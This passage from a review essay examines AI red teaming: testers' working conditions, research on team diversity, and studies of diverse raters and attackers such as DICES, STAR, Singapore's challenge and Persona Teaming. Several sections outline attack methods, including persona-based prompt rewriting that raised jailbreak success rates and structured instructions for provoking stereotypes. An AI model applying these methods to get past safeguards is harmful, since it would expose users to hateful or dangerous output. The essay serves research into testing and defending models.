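In both these accounts and the Chinese interviews, findings arrive when changes are expensive, testers don't control the repairs, and lists of known harms narrow the search. One of Singh and colleagues' interviewees had noticed that testers given a list fall back on it even after being told to look further. Singh and colleagues, like Ren and colleagues, also worry that testers who know too little about a system don't know where to look, while those who know it too well become complacent.

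The two groups of interviewees differ on when to red team. Most of the practitioners Singh and colleagues spoke to thought it worked best after other assessments but before release, because by then the purpose of the product is clear. Ren and colleagues want it throughout development. Both have a point, since late tests are better at finding realistic flaws, but those flaws are harder to get fixed. A company could test the design early, while it is still easy to change, and attack the finished product later. It would then need to leave enough time before launch to act on what the testers found.

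### Pay, status and psychological strain

A red team's finding may also have no effect because of who delivers it. On one government project that Ren and colleagues heard about, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who finds a flaw in the architecture has to tell far more experienced people, who may also influence the intern's next job, that their work is unsafe. That conversation is unlikely to go well unless the intern or the manager is exceptional.

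*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), an essay by Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues at Microsoft Research, discusses how red teamers' working conditions vary. Employees have relatively secure jobs but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming task. Outside experts sometimes receive prestige, job opportunities or credits for using a company's models instead of money. Companies also pass work to vendors, often overseas, whose workers have fewer protections. The essay states that it uses no internal information from Microsoft and is not based on a particular study. It is more useful for its questions than as evidence of how common these conditions are.

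Poor pay can make the tests worse. Singh and colleagues report that some of Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 took shortcuts to finish more tasks and earn more. They would ask the model for an insulting term for some group, with the term starting with a certain letter, then change the group or the letter and ask again. This produced many attacks but little new information. By contrast, an academic who tested models under contract for several companies said each job taught her something she could use in the next. She also acknowledged that she didn't depend on the income, and that temporary work without benefits was different for people who did.

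Testers also have to read, watch and sometimes invent disturbing material. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said his company gave some guidance in meetings but left staff responsible for their own mental health. Another found long hours of labelling harmful content exhausting, and said the labels were meant to train automated tools that might eventually do this work instead of people.

At one company, managers gradually moved the job of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women. The woman who described this said some men had left or moved to other tasks after finding that the work affected their private lives. Managers saw women as more "stable" and less likely to quit. This account comes mainly from one of only two women in the study, so it shows that this can happen but not that it is typical.

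Gillespie and colleagues compare red teamers with the content moderators who remove violent and sexual posts from social media, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Red teaming may add a different strain, because testers have to imagine harmful content as well as see it. Someone checking whether a model would help a child abuser may spend the day writing prompts as if they were one. Psychologists use the term "moral injury" for the distress people feel when they act against their own moral code, even for a good reason. The comparison is plausible, but Gillespie and colleagues say there is little empirical research on how red teaming affects people psychologically.

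Companies and organisers can warn people about the material, encourage breaks, and let them choose topics or opt out. Some also offer counselling. At a large public exercise in 2023, nobody used the on-call therapists, and the organisers took this as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may avoid help because of stigma or because they don't realise they need it. At a company, they may also fear for their jobs. Low use of counselling is therefore hard to interpret, as is a low number of reported injuries.

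Automation could handle some of the worst material. But if managers start to think of red teaming as a job for software, they may spend less on support for the people who still have to judge the hardest cases.

### What these interviews cannot establish

Two groups of researchers interviewed different people under different governments and heard similar explanations for why findings lead to no action. That is a good reason to think the problems are real, but the interviews don't show how common they are, because neither group counted how many findings companies fixed, delayed or ignored. If a company repairs 95 out of 100 serious flaws, a tester may well spend the interview talking about the other five.

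The people who talk to researchers may also be unrepresentative. Testers with frustrating experiences could be keener to talk, while confidentiality agreements keep others silent. The second problem may have affected Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' recruitment. Of the 16 people they invited from industry, 3 accepted, compared with 19 of the 60 others. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the suspicion that the people closest to commercial products are the hardest to reach.

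Most of the stories also come from one side. The leaders who stopped the weather test might say that the team had gone beyond its agreed scope, or that they fixed the flaw later. The tester who never heard what became of his report cannot know whether anyone acted on it. Ren and colleagues' recommendation to bring in red teams earlier is a sensible inference from what people told them, but they did not compare companies that had done so with companies that had not.

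The New York trial suggests a way to get better evidence. Researchers could take every serious finding from a set of red-team exercises and check after 120 days what the company had done about it, who had decided and why. They would need access to the company's internal records and staff, and permission to publish the result even if it was embarrassing.

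## General research on whether diverse teams perform better

Interviews with red teamers can suggest why a company ignored a flaw, but not whether a more diverse team would have found more flaws. Researchers have studied that question for decades, mostly in teams outside AI. The argument that diversity helps starts from simple probability.

### What independent testers add

Suppose three testers each have a 40% chance of finding a certain flaw. If they all try and miss the same things, the second and third testers add nothing, and the team finds the flaw 40% of the time. If their chances are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, so the team finds it 78.4% of the time.

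A company might have to accept weaker testers to get independent ones. If one of three independent testers finds a flaw 40% of the time and the other two find it only 20% of the time, the team misses it with probability 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 38.4%, and finds it 61.6% of the time. Three identical testers who each find it 60% of the time would do slightly worse, because they all find or miss the same flaws and so the team also finds it 60% of the time. A company can therefore gain by hiring weaker testers, as long as they miss different things.

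This result depends heavily on the testers being independent. Suppose none of the three would look where 30% of the flaws are, and each finds any other flaw with probability 4/7, so each still finds 40% of all flaws on average. The team then finds 0.7 × (1 − (3/7)³), or about 64.5% of flaws, and a hundred such testers could not find more than 70%. Real testers probably fall somewhere between identical and independent, because they learn from the same examples and some flaws are hard for everyone.

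The calculation also assumes that testers report what they find and that somebody acts on it. A company that fixes only half of what its independent team finds will fix 39.2% of the flaws, slightly fewer than a company that fixes everything its identical testers find.

### Hong and Page's theorem

Hong and Page (2004) argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a team picked at random from a varied population of capable problem solvers can beat a team of the best individuals. The short version of this claim is "diversity trumps ability". In a 2007 book, Page wrote that it was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true".

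An example adapted from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows how it works. A plan has four possible versions, A, B, C and D, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Ana can turn A into B and C into D, but she cannot improve B. Ben can only turn B into C, and Cara can only turn A into B. If each version is equally likely to be the starting point, Ana ends with an average of 0.75 and the others with about 0.69, so she is the best individual.

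Three copies of Ana do no better than one, because they all stop at B when they start from A. Ana and Ben always reach D, because Ben gets her past the point where she is stuck. Even Ben and Cara, the two weaker solvers, average about 0.81 together, but they reach D only if they start there.

The theorem holds only under fairly strict conditions:

- Everyone ranks the possible solutions in the same way, exactly one solution is best, and no two are equally good.
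- Nobody ever makes a solution worse.
- Each solver sometimes fails when working alone, and one solver has the best average.
- Wherever the work stops short of the best solution, someone in the population can improve it.
- Members take turns, each starting from where the last one stopped, and extra copies of a solver add nothing.
- Whoever picks the team can draw as many copies of each solver as they like.

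The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), illustrates the proof with a die, where each face stands for one of six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six faces, and by assumption all six solvers together always reach the best solution. If the die is thrown 10,000 times instead, the best fifty solvers will almost certainly all be copies of the single best one, who sometimes fails, so the random fifty do better.

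Thompson objects that Hong and Page's theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She also found that the theorem was wrong as originally stated, because it left out the condition that no two solutions are equally good. Page had used the theorem to give advice on picking two hundred employees from thousands of applicants, but an employer can't hire fifty copies of the best applicant. People who work together don't behave like copies either; for example, ten people painting a house will divide up the walls.

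Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which Thompson repeated. Each solver looked for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle, using three step sizes between 1 and 20, such as 6, 10 and 17. It moved forward whenever a step led to a higher value, and stopped when none of its three steps did. Ten solvers picked at random did better together than the ten that did best alone. This may be because some of the best solvers were so similar. In Thompson's list of the ten best, three used 6, 10 and 17 in different orders, and two more used 4, 12 and 13.

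Thompson nevertheless thinks the random team won because it was random. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve a search. She built teams with the highest possible diversity scores, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. But the score, taken from Hong and Page, counts only the positions in which two lists differ. It therefore rates (10, 6, 17) and (17, 10, 6) as completely different, although both solvers get stuck at the same points and neither can help the other.

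In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Singer defended the explanation based on diversity and asked for more clarity about how to measure diversity. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn called Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, but found her discussion of randomness valuable. Reijula and Kuorikoski repeated and analysed the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022), and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when. Romaniega replaced the assumptions with ones he considered more realistic, including a ban on copies, and got a theorem in which ability beats diversity.

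The model still supports a modest conclusion. As the philosopher Mayo-Wilson puts it, choosing the best individuals is not always the best way to build a team, even though it works for a relay race. This is useful to know, but the example of the three testers above shows it without a theorem.

The theorem is also about methods, not demographic traits. Its solvers are search rules with no gender, nationality or age, and it leaves out the misunderstanding and resentment that can arise between people. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, which announced the research, explained that diversity here meant differences in how people represent and attack a problem, not necessarily differences in identity. Using the theorem to argue for demographic diversity therefore requires separate evidence that people of different backgrounds search differently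 on the task in question. They may do so when spotting an insult in Hindi, for example, but not when looking for a bug in a payment system.

For red teaming, the most doubtful condition is that somebody can always make an improvement. It assumes that the whole population has no shared blind spot, and a company would like to find out whether that is true. The condition that nobody makes things worse can also fail, as it did with the psychologists' questionnaires in the Chinese therapy product.

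Whether diversity or ability matters more also depends on the task. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012), earlier research found that diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity, and that ability tends to matter more for hard technical or mathematical problems. Threat modelling and red teaming involve both kinds of task, so a company might want a diverse group to estimate how likely an attack is and its best programmer to test whether it works.

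### What hundreds of studies of real teams found

Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) did the largest review so far, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*. It was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted their plan before they collected the data, so they had less room to choose an analysis for its result. They searched in 13 languages and pooled 2,638 correlations from 615 reports. A positive correlation means that more diverse teams performed better.

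| Kind of diversity | Correlations pooled | Average correlation | Range for about 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic, such as gender, age and nationality | 1,105 | 0.014 | −0.178 to 0.205 |
| Cognitive, such as degree subject, education level and values | 747 | 0.020 | −0.171 to 0.212 |
| Job-related, meaning professional function and length of service | 786 | 0.042 | −0.150 to 0.233 |
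| All kinds | 2,638 | 0.024 | −0.167 to 0.215 |

Functional diversity falls partly under "cognitive" and partly under "job-related" in this table. All the averages are positive and probably not due to chance, but they are tiny. Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance to call any correlation below 0.1 insubstantial. If we split teams into two halves by how diverse they are in profession and length of service, a correlation of 0.042 would mean that roughly 51% of the more diverse teams performed above the median, compared with 49% of the less diverse teams.

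Earlier reviews reported larger effects in both directions, often from much less data, so someone arguing for or against diverse teams can easily find a review that supports their view. Wallrich and colleagues list a 2009 review that found a correlation of 0.15 for job-relevant diversity and −0.13 for differences in background, using only 23 results. A 2010 review found that cultural diversity was associated with more creativity (0.16) but not with better performance (−0.02).

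The averages were somewhat higher for work that resembles red teaming. The correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams, compared with 0.020 for other teams, and 0.056 for creative or innovative outcomes. For creative outcomes, the advantage came from cognitive and job-related diversity, not demographic diversity. Teams that were diverse in those two ways also had better results when tasks were harder. But all these averages are below 0.1, which is too small to promise a manager a noticeable improvement.

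The link between diversity and performance depended somewhat on national culture. Diversity was associated with better performance in countries where people expect power to be shared more equally, perhaps because junior members there find it easier to contradict the boss. The link did not clearly depend on how long a team had worked together or how closely its members had to cooperate.

The results also depended on how researchers measured performance. Job-related diversity looked better and demographic diversity looked worse when people rated teams than when researchers used objective measures. On objective measures, both had a correlation of 0.025 with performance. Raters may be judging teams partly by their beliefs about mixed teams. An executive who rates a red team by impression could make the same mistake, so a count of confirmed flaws would be a better guide.

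These figures have weaknesses despite the large sample. Almost all come from observing existing teams, so a successful company may have become diverse because it could afford to recruit widely. About 43% of the data concerned top management teams, and only 9% of the results on demographic diversity were about race or ethnicity. Journals also seem less likely to publish significant negative results on demographic diversity than positive ones. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the expected negative results were published, so even 0.014 may be slightly too high.

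### How an average near zero can hide gains and losses

The last column of the table, which shows how much the correlation varies, is more interesting than the averages. The correlation would be above roughly 0.2 in about one case in ten, and below roughly −0.17 in another one in ten. If diversity helped half of all teams find ten more flaws a month and made the other half find ten fewer, the average effect would be zero, but it would still be very useful for a manager to know which half their team was in.

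Gains and losses can also cancel out within one team. A lawyer and a biologist may notice different dangers but fail to understand each other. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues pooled results from 38,304 teams and found that demographic diversity was associated with more social categorisation, in which people divide their colleagues into "us" and "them". This can make people less willing to share what they know, so the team misses out on some of the knowledge that diversity brings.

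More diversity may also help only up to a point, or it may hurt at moderate levels and help again at higher ones. A team with one psychologist and nine engineers might ignore the psychologist, and a team with five of each might split into two camps. Most studies report a single straight-line correlation, which would not show these patterns. Of the English-language reports that Wallrich and colleagues used, 33 tested for a curved relationship, but only one tested properly for a turning point.

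Nobody can yet say with much confidence which teams gain from diversity. None of the factors that Wallrich and colleagues planned to test explained as much as 5% of the differences between results. Psychological safety is the obvious candidate, because a tester who is the only one to notice a flaw has to be willing to mention it. But too few studies measured it for Wallrich and colleagues to test its effect, and those that did all reported that it was good.

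Red teams may gain more from diversity than these averages suggest, because only one member needs to find a flaw, whereas everyone on a sales team or board usually needs to work together. Red teamers can also search separately and pool their reports, which avoids much of the friction. This is only an argument by analogy, and the few studies with AI red teamers and raters are better evidence. Still, the argument suggests that a company should let varied testers work alone before they meet, so that the most senior one doesn't set the direction for everybody.

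### McKinsey's claim about executives

The best-known evidence for diversity in business comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which found in reports from 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2023 that companies with more ethnically diverse executives had higher profit margins than others in their industry. According to Personnel Today, the 2023 report found that companies in the top quarter for ethnic diversity among senior staff were 39% more likely to outperform their competitors than companies in the bottom quarter. For example, if 40% of companies in the bottom quarter outperformed their competitors, about 56% of those in the top quarter would.

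McKinsey and its staff have often presented this as cause and effect. *Does Diversity Deliver Better Firm Financial Performance* (Hand and Green, 2021) quotes Vivian Hunt, a co-author of the first three reports, as saying that leading companies pursue diversity because it is "driving real business results". It also points out that the reports quietly acknowledge the problem of causation. *Discernment matters even more* (2024), by the finance professor Alex Edmans, accuses McKinsey of doubling down in its 2023 report, which called the business case the strongest yet.

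The main difficulty is that McKinsey measured profits over several years but ethnic diversity only at the end of that period. A company that earned a lot between 2015 and 2018 and then appointed a more diverse board would count as evidence that diversity raises profits. John Hand and Jeremiah Green told Chicago Booth, a business school, that McKinsey's results indicate the reverse, that higher profits lead to more diversity. A company with fewer crises has more time and money to spend on diversity.

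Green and Hand (2024), in *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, then tried to reproduce the result. They applied McKinsey's own measure of executives' racial and ethnic diversity to the companies that were in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, at the end of 2019. They found no statistically significant link between diversity and profit margins over the previous five years, or between diversity and several other financial measures, including total return to shareholders.

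This was in effect what Green and Hand call a "quasi-replication" rather than an exact repeat, because McKinsey had chosen its own set of large companies from around the world. McKinsey may have found a real correlation among those companies, but if the effect were as large and general as its staff imply, one would expect to see some sign of it in the S&P 500. In the wider research, Wallrich and colleagues likewise found an average correlation of only 0.011 between diversity in top teams and company finances, which they could not distinguish from zero.

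None of this shows that diverse executives make a company less profitable, and a company may have good moral or legal reasons to recruit more widely whatever the effect on profits. But McKinsey's claim would be of little use for AI safety even if it were true. A company can raise its profits by launching sooner, so higher profits don't necessarily mean that its executives listen to their red team.

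### Real and appointed dissenters

A diverse team is useful only if its members say what they think. Some organisations try to guarantee this by appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan. This is easier than finding people who really disagree, and it lets a critic object without seeming disloyal.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which one member truly held a minority view with groups in which someone was assigned to argue that view. The groups with a true dissenter came up with more and better solutions. Groups with a devil's advocate did worse even when the other members knew that the advocate believed the assigned position, so the role itself seems to have weakened the effect. People may take an argument less seriously if they think the speaker had to make it.

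A related 2001 experiment by Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. A team could therefore finish a staged debate more confident in a bad plan and believing that it had examined the plan thoroughly.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) studied how groups look for information before a decision. Groups whose members really preferred different options were less inclined to seek only information that supported their favourite. Appointing a devil's advocate also helped, but not as much. So an appointed critic may be better than no critic when everybody agrees, but is not a substitute for a colleague who actually opposes a launch.

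These were short experiments in which the participants had little to lose. At a company, a true dissenter may be risking a promotion, and colleagues may tire of them over time. The experiments also measured ideas, solutions and choices of information, not whether a group prevented an accident. Even real dissent can fail to prevent one, as Boisjoly's did before the Challenger launch.

In another technique, everyone imagines that the plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it as the "premortem". Before releasing an email assistant, for instance, each team member would imagine that it is six months later and the assistant has leaked thousands of private messages, then write down how that happened. This gives people who already have doubts an excuse to express them, without anyone having to play the dissenter.

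The evidence for premortems is encouraging but thin. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer explanations, with more concrete events, when they treated an outcome as certain. It made little difference whether people imagined looking back at the event or forward to it. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons or criticising it did.

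Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and a longer list of reasons may not include the right one. Neither study followed real projects to see whether teams that had imagined failure went on to avoid it. A premortem also can't reveal a risk that nobody on the team knows about, since people who have never heard of prompt injection won't imagine it as the cause. But a premortem takes perhaps an hour, and a company could check its value by keeping the lists and comparing them with what later went wrong.

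## Tests of diverse red teams and raters on AI systems

Sales teams and company boards are poor proxies for red teams, so studies in which people attacked AI systems or judged their output are more useful. These studies often merge two questions: whether different people find different flaws, and whether they judge the same output differently.

Suppose a chatbot makes a sneering remark about caste when a user asks it to plan a wedding in Chennai. A tester from Ohio may never ask about such a wedding, or may see the remark and not realise that it is an insult. The company needs other testers to solve the first problem, but for the second it could keep its testers and show their transcripts to other raters. The evidence on how different people judge outputs is better than the evidence on which problems they find, probably because researchers can show everyone the same conversation and compare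 the answers.

### Raters who disagree about the same conversation

Homan and Taylor (2022), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, found that raters from different regions differed significantly in how safe they judged a chatbot's conversations to be, as did raters recruited through different annotation platforms. A company that compares raters in Delhi with raters in Denver should therefore recruit both through the same platform, or it may mistake a difference between platforms for a difference between cultures.

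Homan and Taylor then worked with researchers at Google on a much larger collection of judgements, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). It covers conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the part that compares groups most closely, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. Most datasets of this kind have only three to five raters per conversation. A second part has 990 conversations and includes raters from India, but each person rated only some of the conversations.

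Aroyo and colleagues counted a rater's judgement of a conversation as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any of the questions. 33% of the judgements were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and 6% were "unsure". The researchers concluded that some demographic traits influence people's views of safety more than others.

Raters in the same demographic group also disagree with each other. On one measure of agreement, Latino raters agreed with each other most. On two others, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. So a company can't learn what Black users think by hiring one Black rater. Aroyo and colleagues treat demographic traits as rough proxies for experiences that are hard to measure directly. Two women of the same age and ethnicity may have had very different experiences.

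Some of the disagreement between raters comes from carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues discarded 19 of the 123 raters, including people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. This is sensible, although someone who labels everything safe may be hard to offend rather than lazy. Quality checks can also unbalance a group that researchers had carefully balanced, as 14 of the 19 discarded raters were men.

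Professional background also seems to matter. In-house safety experts had also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority in 34% of cases. The experts judged 30% of all conversations unsafe when the majority judged them safe, and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts may have been better at spotting harm, or they may have known the company's rules better, since they write the guidelines that raters follow.

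### What a majority vote discards

Developers usually want one label for each conversation, and a majority vote is the easiest way to get it. After the quality check, 104 raters remained in DICES, 23 of them Black. If all 23 rated a remark unsafe and the other 81 rated it safe, the majority label would be "safe". It would also be "safe" if 23 raters from a mix of groups had rated the remark unsafe because they misread the question. The majority label is the same in both cases, although the first suggests that the remark would insult Black users.

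Small panels make this worse. If a company drew panels of three at random from the 104 raters, nearly half would have no Black member, and only about one in eight would have the two or more needed for a majority. Hiring more raters in the same proportions wouldn't help, because Black raters would still be a minority.

The company could instead record who gave which answer and send a conversation for review whenever most members of any one group call it unsafe. This would also flag more harmless conversations, because the more groups the company checks, the more likely it is that most members of one will call a harmless conversation unsafe by chance. Someone would still have to decide whose judgement counts on which subject.

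### Google DeepMind's STAR study

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) studied both how people find flaws in a model and how they judge them. In January 2024, 225 people attacked a proprietary language model, producing 8,360 conversations. A partly overlapping group of 286 people rated the conversations.

Software assembled the instructions for each attack from up to five parts: the rule to break, how aggressive to be, what kind of user to imitate, a topic the tester chose, and a demographic group to target. Only attacks involving hate speech or stereotypes could have a target group, which was a combination of race and gender. For example, a tester might have to make the model stereotype Asian women while pretending to want entertainment.

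Half of the attacks on a demographic group came from testers who belonged to that group, and half came from outsiders. Raters normally belonged to the group too, but Weidinger and colleagues also collected ratings from outsiders for comparison. The last column of the table gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

| | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | Probability |
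|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who thought the model broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Raters who thought it broke the stereotype rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both rules together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |
| Attacks that broke the rule the tester was aiming at | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

(The running text of the paper gives 30% for outsiders on both rules together, but its tables give 38% or 39%, which fits the figures for the separate rules better.)

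Matching changed how people judged hate speech by about nine percentage points, but had no clear effect on how often their attacks succeeded. The second result fits poorly with the claim by Majumdar and colleagues that diverse participation is "essential for comprehensive risk discovery", but doesn't refute it, because a success rate measures how often attacks work, not how many distinct flaws they expose. Members of a group and outsiders could succeed equally often while exposing quite different stereotypes, in which case a company would want both. The detailed instructions may also have helped outsiders catch up, since they specified whom everyone should target.

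The comparison of raters is also limited, because members and outsiders mostly judged different conversations. Only 17% of the conversations had ratings from both groups. All the participants lived in the United States, and they tested the model only in English.

Members of a targeted group and outsiders tended to object to different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when a user expressed a prejudice and the model failed to challenge it. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark is aimed at have more authority to say whether it is hateful. That seems reasonable, but a company that used only those raters might miss some of what the outsiders noticed.

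Two raters judged each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If they were two or more points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate judgement. All three judgements stayed on record, which preserved much of what a majority vote would have discarded. The explanations also showed that some disagreements were about the rules. For instance, raters differed on whether a short story that contains a stereotype promotes it. A company could settle that by rewriting the rule.

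Agreement between raters was still only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Weidinger and colleagues describe the arbitrators' reasoning as mostly careful, but there is no independent standard of hatefulness to show whether the arbitrators' verdicts were more accurate.

### What comes from better instructions

STAR's other main result was even coverage of the groups and harms that the researchers wanted to test, which came mostly from the instructions. Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples of conversations from several sources by subject. Bias about women, including women of particular races, made up about a quarter of the STAR sample, compared with 4% of Anthropic's 2022 attacks and 1% of those from the 2023 exercise at DEF CON, where instructions were more open. Matching still required a diverse pool of people, and coverage was thinner where recruitment fell short,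 as it did for non-binary people and for Asian and Hispanic men.

Because the software combined races and genders at random, the researchers also found that the model was more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about some combinations, such as certain groups of women of colour, than its separate results for race and gender would suggest. If testers had chosen their own targets, they might not have produced enough conversations about each combination to show this.

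Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the older exercises are not a proper control group, because they used different models, tasks and people. Their map of subjects is still useful because it also includes conversations that real users had flagged as going wrong. About 44% of the flagged conversations were in two clusters, one about advice and recommendations and the other about software and images. Fewer than 1% of the conversations from the three red-team exercises were in those clusters.

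Many of the flagged conversations were probably just unhelpful, and STAR's testers couldn't upload files as real users might. Even so, three quite different groups of testers all largely ignored the subjects that users complained about most. More diverse recruitment would not have fixed this if the task led testers to other subjects.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how much instructions matter when an AI model does the attacking. They took five sets of instructions written for human testers, including ones from Anthropic and Meta, and had a model rewrite them into 45 versions that varied in which risks they named and how precisely. An attacking model then used every version against five other models, making 22,500 attacks in all.

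Very broad and very specific descriptions of a risk both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Success rates were higher with instructions that gave examples of harm and lower with instructions that defined it. The experiment used only five original texts, so it is hard to separate the effect of a definition from that of the rest of the text, and people may respond differently from models. But the experiment is a good reason to give every team the same briefing when comparing them. Otherwise, a researcher might credit a team's diversity for a difference caused by better-written instructions.

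### Local knowledge in Singapore and South Korea

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) held a red-teaming challenge with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in subjects such as linguistics and sociology, tested four models for cultural bias. The models included Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced. Before the event, experts from each country chose the biases that mattered most there. India's group added caste to the usual categories, and South Korea's added physical appearance.

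Testers had to write as ordinary users would. One asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean men in prison, one for gambling, one for drunkenness and one for drug use, with suitable names. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. In Singapore these are recognisably Chinese, Indian and Malay names, and the tester flagged the answer because the pairings followed racial stereotypes. A tester who couldn't place the names would have seen nothing wrong and reported nothing, so finding a flaw like this is hard to separate from judging it.

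During the in-person event, testers flagged 2,209 responses, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased. They accepted 67.2% of the flagged responses in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English. A later online round with 308 people produced another 1,887 accepted cases.

IMDA takes the gap between languages as a sign that safeguards work less well outside English, but warns that it could also reflect the testers' language skills or how common a bias is in each culture. Part of the gap could also come from differences between graders, because IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English responses at the event, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. The scoring system also affected the results. About 86% of successes took only one prompt, but testers earned three points for succeeding with one prompt and only one point if they needed three.

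Because the testers were looking for bias in their own cultures, the challenge doesn't show how many of these flaws outsiders would have missed. The testers differed from a typical company red team in nationality and profession, and the results don't show which of the two helped. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues that public exercises like this one draw on the diversity of a whole country and so find testers who know its norms. That may become true of larger exercises, but the 54 invited experts in this one were not a representative sample of nine countries.

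IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later round, in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries looked for data leaks in AI applications. This would be a good setting for comparing local and foreign testers, because judges from different cultures should rarely disagree about whether an application has revealed someone's private data.

In the South Korean study *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had faced prejudice for attending universities outside Seoul. The participants used their experience of discrimination to work out how to provoke biased answers. Some found the work stressful and thought worse of their own group afterwards, though taking part also gave people a sense of agency.

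All 20 testers belonged to the stereotyped group, so the study has no outsiders to compare them with. Kim and colleagues also turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. This was humane, but it means a team of affected people may lack those the prejudice has hurt most.

The race and gender labels in STAR would not have included university prestige or caste. Local people may therefore be most useful before any attack begins, when a company writes its threat model and decides which harms to look for. The STAR results suggest that once a target is on the list, an outsider may attack it about as successfully as a local person.

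### Invented identities for an automated attacker

In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to bring identity into automated red teaming. Their software starts with a known harmful prompt and has GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite it as a particular person might. The researchers wrote four characters by hand: a political strategist, a historical revisionist, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. In other runs, the software kept generating new characters and used the ones that best suited the prompt.

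In the baseline run, without characters, 11% of attacks produced an unsafe answer. The figure rose to 28% with the revisionist and 18% with the strategist, but only to 13% with the mother or the yoga instructor. With characters invented by the software, it was 23% for experts and 15% for ordinary users. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 144.1%.

Every character was GPT-4o with a different prompt, so the results don't show that hiring people with more varied identities would improve human red teams. Prompting the model to play a yoga instructor instead of a strategist doesn't give it any new knowledge, whereas a tester who grew up in Busan knows things that a colleague from Boston doesn't. GPT-4o was also the target and the judge, so an insult that it couldn't recognise might go undetected in all three roles.

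The most successful run used the historical revisionist throughout instead of a diverse team, and its prompts repeated more of the same words than those in the baseline run. Asking a model to be a historical revisionist is probably best understood as telling it what to attack, and Feffer and colleagues found that such instructions can change success rates even when the attacker stays the same. Deng and colleagues' technique is useful for finding more flaws automatically, but their results would be the same if diversity made no difference to human teams.

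### Who is on the red teams

Weidinger and colleagues found that very few red teaming reports document who took part, which limits what researchers can learn by comparing companies' existing red teams. In the earlier studies they cite, most red teamers identified as white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and men often outnumbered women.

Their own group was more varied. About 56% were women, 55% were White, 24% were Black, 13% were Hispanic and 7% were Asian, and people could choose more than one ethnicity. Only 1% were 65 or older. A company that recruited this way would be much more likely to spot racist remarks, but might still miss chatbot replies that are condescending to older people.

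Some reports describe red teamers' skills rather than their demographics. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper about filters that block jailbreaks, Anthropic reports inviting 405 people to attack its system. Applicants described themselves as beginners, hobbyists or full-time bug-bounty hunters, and most of those invited had jailbroken models before. Experience is probably more relevant to this task than age or ethnicity. It would also be useful to know whether they had all learned from the same sources.

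Companies have a fair reason not to publish a full profile of a small team, because readers might identify its members. They could still publish totals across a year's exercises and let people decline to answer, as about one in ten of STAR's participants did.

### Alignment failures and catastrophic misuse

None of these studies assigned people to uniform and mixed red teams and counted the distinct flaws each team found. Nor did any vary who looked for alignment failures or catastrophic misuse. Feffer and colleagues included requests for instructions to make the poison ricin, but they varied the wording of the brief rather than the people.

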